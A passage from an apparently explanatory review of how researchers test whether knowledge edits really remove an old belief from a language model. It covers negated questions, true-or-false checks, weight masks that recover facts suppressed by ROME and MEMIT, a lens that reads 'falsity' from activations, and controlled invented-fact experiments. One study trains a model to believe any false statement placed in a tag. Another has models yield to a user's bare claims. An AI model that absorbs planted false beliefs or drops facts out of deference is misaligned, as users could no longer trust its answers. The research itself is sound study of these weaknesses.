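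On three of the four sets, the model usually gave the new answer even where the word "not" made it wrong. The reverse experiment, which used negated edits from CounterFact such as "Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English", had a similar result. When given the plain statement to complete, the model gave the negated answer ("English" in this example) 81.5% of the time. According to the paper, this happens because editing methods tie the subject's name directly to the new answer, and the words in between have little influence.

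It also claims that all nine editors collapse on all four sets, which is too strong. With Llama on Wiki-Counterfact, the editors gave the new answer to 4% to 8% of the negated questions. The experiment also lacks a baseline from unedited models, which may ignore "not" fairly often too.

A failure on negated questions is better evidence about the new answer than about the old one. If a corrected model completes "The integral sign was not introduced by" with "Leibniz", it hasn't properly learned the correction, but it may no longer believe that Newton introduced the sign. "Newton" would be a correct completion here, so an investigator who counted every appearance of the old name as a return of the old belief would mark a correct answer as a failure.

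The true-or-false results come closer to testing whether the old belief survives. The scores leave out statements that the model accepted both before and after the edit, so most of the failures are statements that it rejected both times. After MEMIT edited Qwen2.5-7B, the model accepted only 37.3% of the new CounterFact statements, though it gave the new answer to 93.4% of the plain questions.

A model can reject the new statement without believing the old one. After 2,000 edits, for example, it may be more inclined to answer "false" to everything. The investigator should therefore ask about both versions, as in the first diagnosis. If the model accepts the Newton statement and rejects the Leibniz one, the misconception has probably survived, but if it rejects both, the test is inconclusive.

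### Recovering the original fact from edited weights

Access to the weights allows a more direct approach, which is to undo part of an edit and see whether the old answer returns. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, did this with a mask, a table of zeros and ones that switches some of the edited weights off and leaves the others alone. They worked in three steps:

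1. They used ROME to make 3,000 separate edits to facts from CounterFact and saved the edited weight matrix Ŵ from each.
2. They trained a single mask K for all of them. In the masked model, with weights Ŵ ⊙ K (each weight multiplied by its zero or one), the original answer had to become more probable than the new one. The training also aimed to switch off no more than about a tenth of the weights and to keep the model's predictions close to those it made before the edit.
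3. They applied the mask to 1,700 edits that had played no part in the training.

They did the same for MEMIT with 1,000 training edits and 1,000 test edits. The table shows how often the original answer was more probable than the new one in the test edits.

| Editor and model | Weights switched off | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 0.2% | 82% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 0.0% | 79% |
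| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 1.7% | 68% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 7.2% | 74% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 0.2% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 0.0% | 70% |

In one example, an edit makes the model output "krypton" as the element Marie Curie discovered. A mask trained on other people's discoveries can't contain the fact that she discovered radium, so if it brings "radium" back, the information must come from the rest of the model. The ROME mask also worked on ten kinds of relation absent from its training data, though less well on Llama (59%) than on GPT-2 XL (77%).

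Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts without erasing them. In GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME edits produced a signal for the new answer about 35 times as strong as the normal signal for the original one, and attention in later layers amplified it. A mask that switches off some weights removed most of this excess attention and left the later feed-forward modules working much as they had before the edit. When the researchers kept the mask on during new edits, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so the edits seem to depend on the masked weights.

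Xie and colleagues instead attribute the return of the old answer to attention in the later layers. Both accounts could be right if those layers pass on whichever signal is strongest. The edit supplies a strong signal for the new answer, and a paragraph about the old answer supplies a competing signal.

The old fact's survival after a ROME edit isn't very surprising, since ROME changes only one module. Suppression would also help explain why later fine-tuning can erase edits, because the fine-tuning might weaken the signal that suppresses the old answer.

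However, the percentages are weaker evidence of recovery than they seem. The measure only compares two answers, and the mask was trained to favour the original one. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of 0.045, so for many of these facts it can't have had a firm belief to recover. A second measure partly addresses this objection. In 60 to 78% of the test edits, the masked model's most likely next token matched that of the unedited model. But Holmov and colleagues report no control with facts the model never knew, which would show how often the mask favours the original answer for reasons other than recovering a belief.

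All the original answers in this experiment were also true. The model's other knowledge could have helped them return, and it might give a misconception less support. Nobody seems to have tried the mask on an edit that corrected a real error.

### Whether the model marks a statement as false

This kind of mask requires a small, known set of edited weights, so investigators can't use it for corrections made in the prompt and would find it hard to apply to ordinary fine-tuning. In those cases, they can look for signs that the model represents the new answer as false. Sutradhar and Roger did this with the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words they make the model more likely to use.

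Researchers wanted to build one model that would believe any statement placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly 1,000 false facts, putting the relevant fact in the tag before each document. They then tested the model on 25 false facts it had never seen. For comparison, they trained 25 other models in the usual way, each on documents about one of those 25 facts.

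They call their measure a falsity readout. As the model processes each token of an answer that goes along with the false fact, the lens translates the model's middle-layer activations into words. The experimenters record how strongly "false", "wrong", "incorrect", "mistaken" and similar words appear, including Chinese ones, which Qwen models tend to use, and average the results over the answer. A high readout suggests that the model is repeating something it takes to be untrue.

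When the tag contained a false fact, the readout was high in the unmodified model and low in the model trained with tags. The low readout was about the same as for true facts, and about the same as in a model trained on that false fact.

The lens could still detect disbelief after models were trained on documents about a single false fact. These models had a low readout for that fact but a high one for false facts they had not been trained on. This comparison matters because Sutradhar and Roger fitted the lens to the unmodified model. If fine-tuning had changed the activations so much that the lens no longer worked, that could also have explained the low readout.

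The check is less complete for the model trained with tags. When the experimenters put false statements in its prompt outside the tag, the readout was lower than in the unmodified model. Inside the tag, it was lower still, close to zero. The training either made the model somewhat more credulous in general or made the lens somewhat less sensitive.

They also tested whether the models would keep endorsing a false fact when challenged. A simulated user first asked whether the statement was accurate, then said that reliable sources contradicted it, and finally claimed to have checked authoritative references and told the model to correct itself. An attempt counted as a success only if the model endorsed the false fact at the start and after both challenges. They ran 200 attempts on each model, eight for each fact.

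The unmodified model had the highest falsity readout and held to the facts least often. The model trained with tags held to them more often, but less often than the models trained on a single fact, although its readout was as low as theirs. In this comparison, a high readout went with a fragile belief, but a low readout didn't guarantee a firm one. The user never presented any evidence, so some models may have changed their answers out of deference.

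The lens also seems to have an advantage over an ordinary truth probe. In *Believe It or Not*, a probe usually classified a prompted false fact as true even though the model abandoned it under pressure. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiment, the lens marked prompted facts as false in a model that behaved in much the same way. The two experiments used different models and facts, so confirming the advantage would require a direct comparison.

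To check the Newton correction, an investigator would have the corrected model write a few paragraphs that credit Leibniz with the integral sign, and use the lens to look for words such as "wrong" in its middle layers. The investigator would also have the model write about a claim it certainly rejects, such as that Einstein introduced the sign. If such words appear when the model writes about Einstein but not when it writes about Leibniz, that is reasonable evidence that the correction worked.

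### Separating a surviving belief from a suggestion

If a corrected model answers "Newton" again after reading a paragraph about Newton, the old belief may have survived the correction, or the paragraph may have suggested the name. In the second case, a model that never held the belief might give the same answer. Added text and push-back both have this problem. Masks have a similar one, because weakening the signal for "Leibniz" may make the model give whichever name is most familiar.

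A simple control is to suggest a wrong answer that the model never believed. The investigator gives the corrected model one passage about Newton, a similar passage about Euler, and one on the history of printing that names no mathematician. Suppose the model answers "Newton" 60% of the time after the Newton passage and 10% of the time after the printing passage, and "Euler" 40% of the time after the Euler passage. Suggestion alone can apparently produce a wrong name about 40% of the time, so most of the 60% can be explained without a surviving belief.

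The remaining 20 points are still ambiguous. Newton is a more natural guess than Euler for a question about calculus, even for a model with no view on the matter. To remove that difference, researchers would have to control what the model believed in the first place, which they can do with invented facts and two copies of the same model:

1. The first copy trains on documents in which an invented mathematician, Adler, introduces an invented symbol. The second trains on documents that mention Adler and the symbol together just as often but never say who introduced it.
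2. The researchers confirm with reworded and neighbouring questions that only the first copy believes Adler introduced the symbol.
3. Both copies receive the same correction, which credits the symbol to another invented mathematician, Brandt. Training continues until both give "Brandt" equally often, and with equal confidence, when asked directly.
4. Both copies then go through the same added passages, true-or-false questions and challenges.

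If the first copy returns to "Adler" in 50% of cases and the second says "Adler" in 35%, about 15 of the first copy's 50 percentage points come from the earlier belief and the rest from suggestion. If the rates are equal, the tests have measured only how easily the context can sway the model.

The same two copies would also test the internal methods. A mask trained on other edits should bring back "Adler" in the first copy but not in the second. If it does so in both, it is producing a familiar name rather than recovering a belief. The lens should detect more disbelief in Brandt in the first copy, because only that copy had an earlier belief that conflicted with the correction.
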